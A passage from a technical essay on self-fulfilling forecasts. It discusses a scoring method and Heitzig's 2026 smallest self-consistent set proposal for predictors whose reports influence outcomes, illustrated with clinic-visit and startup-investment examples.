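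This removes the reward for frightening people into predictable behaviour. In the example with 200 appointments, forecasts of 120 and 200 would both score zero, the best possible result. The method works on real outcomes and doesn't require separation, so an omitted path does not bring back the reward for predictability. It requires only that some correct forecast exists. However, it does not discourage self-fulfilling forecasts. In the linear example, it gives 140 a better score than 120.

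It also needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast and condition. A national forecast produces one result a week, and dividing the country into regions helps only partly, because the regions share weather and viruses.

### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to forecasts that assume nobody will react to them. People consult a predictor to act on its forecasts, so such a forecast describes a situation that won't occur. In the clinic example, a predictor trained with a path-cutting objective predicts 120 visits, but 130 people come. Heitzig's proposal leaves the forecast's influence in place and removes the predictor's freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers.

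The predictor reports a set $C$. Let $R(C)$ be the result that would follow from reporting $C$. The set is strongly self-consistent if

$$C = \{R(C') : C' \subseteq C\}.$$

The predictor must report a set made up of exactly the values that could result from a reader narrowing that set down. Several sets may meet this condition, and the predictor must report the smallest. Enlarging a set gives it more subsets and so can only add possible results, which means that a smallest solution exists by the Knaster-Tarski theorem.

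In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Reports of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be self-fulfilling, and with no report the probability is 0.4. Starting from 0.4, repeated reactions lead down to 0.1. The smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated values up to 0.4, so it contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer runs from 0.10 to 0.90. Because 0.8 is a tipping point above which reactions lead to 0.9, a small parametric error could change the whole answer if the starting value were close to 0.8.

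Suppose also that reports must be intervals, that raising a single-number forecast never lowers the outcome, and that announcing a range leads to an outcome within the range of outcomes its individual values would produce. The reported interval then runs from the outcome without a report to the value that outcomes approach if each one is announced as the next forecast. For example, if visits would average 120 without a forecast and would approach 140 under repeated forecasts, the agency would report 120 to 140.

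If the model omits a path of influence, the interval is too narrow. The model without referrals gives 120 to about 129, but publishing 129 would bring in 134 people. A model with no influence at all would give a single number, 120, just as a correct model would if forecasts could not affect the outcome. The width of the interval therefore reflects only the influence that the model includes.

Heitzig suggests that the Scaffold in Scientist AI could use the smallest set as its rule for choosing among self-consistent answers, though the Scaffold publishes a single answer rather than a set. The method replaces a list of influence paths with an estimate of how people would react to every possible report. Heitzig leaves open how to obtain that estimate, since we observe only the outcome of the report actually made.
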